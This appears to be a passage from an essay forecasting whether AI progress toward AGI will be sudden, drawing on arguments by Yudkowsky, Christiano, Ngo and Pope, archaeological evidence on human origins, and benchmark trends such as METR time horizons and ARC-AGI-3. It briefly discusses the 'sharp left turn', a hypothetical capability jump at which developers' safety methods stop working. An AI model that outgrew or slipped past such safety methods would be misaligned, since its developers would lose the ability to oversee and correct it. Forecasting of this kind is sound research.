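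Ngo gave a 50 percent probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He gave 30 percent to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Christiano's reply needs both claims to be true, and the chance of that is 15 percent if they are independent. A reader asked why Ngo had nonetheless moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden rise. Ngo answered that each further level of argument increases the chance of having argued about the wrong thing. He was right to be cautious, because even if Christiano's reply fails, we still have only Yudkowsky's light suggestion that the rise will be sudden.

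The second condition is also stricter than Christiano's argument requires. Developers can miss some improvements, as long as they don't leave a very large one unused for a long time. Thousands of researchers now compete to find such improvements, so they are less likely to overlook one for long than researchers were when Minsky and Papert wrote. They could still do so, especially if most of them are working on variations of the same kind of model.

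### What animals lose when they die

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) gives a mechanism for the rise of humans and argues that AI training lacks it. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical leap in an AI's abilities at which its developers' safety methods stop working. The argument goes like this:

1. Animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of this learning disappears when they die. Only small changes in the species' genes carry over.
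2. Brains learn much faster than genomes change. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one.
3. Culture allowed people to pass on part of what they learned. If only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.
4. Human progress would therefore have sped up abruptly when culture began to accumulate, even if individual brains were improving smoothly.
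5. AI developers don't discard nearly all of what their systems learn in this way. They spend most of their computation on training one large model, which keeps the results.
6. So AI has no comparable reserve of wasted learning for a new development to release.

Developers do train each new model largely from scratch, which looks like a similar waste. Pope replies that each model uses so much more computation than the last that the earlier ones hardly matter. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 percent, of the newest model's total. Even if developers could reuse all of it, they would gain much less than people gained from culture.

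The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 100,000, because Pope chose the fraction that survives for illustration, and an update in a brain differs in kind from a change in a population's genes. By his arithmetic, culture should outpace genes even if only one part in a hundred million survives. Chimpanzees pass on some skills, such as using particular tools, and may well exceed that fraction, yet their knowledge has not grown rapidly. Later generations must therefore be able to improve what they learn as well as pass it on. Pope's calculation does not show whether better brains, larger groups or something else made that possible.

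Pope's argument is therefore subject to Jan Kulveit's warning, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, that fire or some other change may have mattered as much. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this kind of uncertainty too. The outline of his 2013 report in *New report* includes the question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain.

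Current models also lose some of what they learn, which Pope's argument mostly leaves out. A company may run many copies of a model at once, and each can work something out during a conversation that its parameters do not retain. If Byrnes is right that lasting learning of this kind is what language models lack, a method that supplied it could let every copy benefit from what the others had learned. This would resemble the beginning of culture, but with much less lost learning to recover, because companies do not spend anything like a billion times as much computation on using their models as on training them. The gain could still be large in fields where written data are scarce, since the models would be learning things that were not in their training text.

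Pope thinks a rapid rise is possible by two other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also collect their own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the start of culture. He also thinks developers would have a better chance to prepare, because they can study early versions of both in existing systems.

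The first route is close to what worried Yudkowsky most. In *Hard takeoff*, he treats self-improvement as the main reason to expect a sudden rise, and human evolution as a much smaller one. If Pope is right, forecasters should drop the evolutionary evidence for a sudden rise, but most of Yudkowsky's case does not depend on it. Pope's argument shows that human history can look as it does without a threshold in individual minds, but not that such a threshold is unlikely.

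### How sudden was the change?

All these explanations assume that humans rose suddenly. Yudkowsky's evidence for this in 2008 included a sudden increase in the sophistication of artefacts when modern humans appeared in Europe, a few tens of thousands of years ago. Archaeologists had already begun to doubt that the change was sudden. In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that modern behaviours had appeared much earlier in Africa, at different times and in different places. They thought the change looked sudden in Europe because people brought these behaviours with them, and because archaeologists had dug more in Europe than in Africa.

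Later finds have mostly supported them. The dates below are approximate, and an older find could change any of them.

| Development | Early evidence (years ago) | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | At least 2.8 million | East Africa |
| Hand axes | 1.76 million | Kenya |
| Use of fire | 1 million | South Africa |
| Making fire | 400,000 | England |
| Pigments, and stone carried over long distances | 300,000 | Kenya |
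| Shell beads | 140,000 | Morocco |
| Patterns engraved on ochre | 75,000–100,000 | South Africa |
| Paintings of animals | 50,000 | Indonesia |

No single date separates people from other hominins. Several developments are older than *Homo sapiens*, so a mutation in our own species could not have caused them. The intervals between developments tend to get shorter, which fits a process that builds on itself. The same pattern would also appear if recent objects survived better. Beads or wooden tools from a million years ago would have had little chance of lasting.

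People at several South African sites made finely worked stone points more than 70,000 years ago, but later people there returned to simpler tools, presumably without having lost the mental ability to make the points. If skills can disappear while brains stay the same, the date when a skill becomes common is a poor guide to when people first became capable of it.

Evidence from Neanderthals also counts against a late threshold. At Krapina in Croatia, archaeologists found eagle talons about 130,000 years old with cut marks and polished surfaces, which suggest that Neanderthals wore them as jewellery. Claims that Neanderthals used pierced and coloured shells in Spain at about the same time are more disputed because the dating is uncertain. The Neanderthal lineage separated from ours more than 500,000 years ago, so either both lineages inherited the ability to make ornaments or each evolved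 it separately. Neither possibility fits the idea that a single change set *Homo sapiens* apart 50,000 years ago. But an interest in ornaments may require much less than general intelligence does.

Skulls also changed gradually. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the insides of fossil skulls with those of living people. The earliest *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, already had brains of modern size, but they were longer and lower than ours. Brain shape became steadily rounder and reached its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, as modern behaviour accumulated. The researchers could not tell from shape alone whether people were thinking differently, but their results allow for continued change in the brain and don't suggest a single leap.

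Like the genetic evidence, archaeology therefore gives fairly good evidence against a sudden switch within our species. It is much weaker evidence that AGI would give people time to prepare. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, which is about 0.05 percent of the history of nervous systems. The simplest argument for a short timeline compresses that history into the seventy years of AI research, and on that scale our species has existed for about two weeks. We have no good reason to trust that conversion, but it shows that a change can be gradual for the people living through it and still be abrupt on another scale.

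### Smooth and sudden progress in AI

Forecasters can also look for a threshold in AI itself. The broadest measure is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that growth became about 90 percent faster after April 2024. Growth has since continued at roughly 15 points a year, so the index shows one change in pace but no sudden jump in the score.

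The research group METR measures time horizons instead. A model's 50 percent horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and their doubling time has shortened to about three or four months. By May 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Reliable measurement therefore ends at about two working days, but a threshold in general ability might matter most on projects that take months.

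Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. The test consists of simple games whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have concluded that models were years away from solving such games.

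But a percentage can make steady progress look sudden, because it hardly moves while a model fails nearly everything. Odds, the ratio of success to failure, are a better scale. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose 86-fold in about four months and then 3.9-fold in about six weeks, or close to threefold per month in both periods. Three scores from two companies' models cannot establish a trend, but they fit steady growth at least as well as they fit a threshold.

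The test also shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one set of software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with another that included OpenAI's own features for managing its context. The model's parameters were the same. It avoided almost all of its earlier failures by making better use of what it had already learned during a game. This is a small example of the unused ability that Pope's argument leaves out, though nobody knows whether similar changes would help as much with ordinary work. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes the model AGI.

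Epoch AI's index stayed close to its trend while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply, so models' general intelligence increased less abruptly than their skill at these games. But a smooth index is limited evidence against a threshold, because averaging many tests hides sudden changes in individual skills, and the index covers only abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Steady improvement can also precede a sudden change. In the calculation about culture, copying improved by equal steps until knowledge began to grow without limit.

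That calculation suggests one possible warning sign. When the share of skills kept rose from 90 to 91 percent, the number of skills doubled, before the next step brought growth without limit. If AI is approaching such a threshold, equal improvements in models should bring larger and larger gains in what they achieve, perhaps first in AI research. Forecasters therefore need to measure those gains as well as test scores. They might get no such warning if AGI depends on a single missing discovery, because models could keep improving at the usual rate until someone made it.
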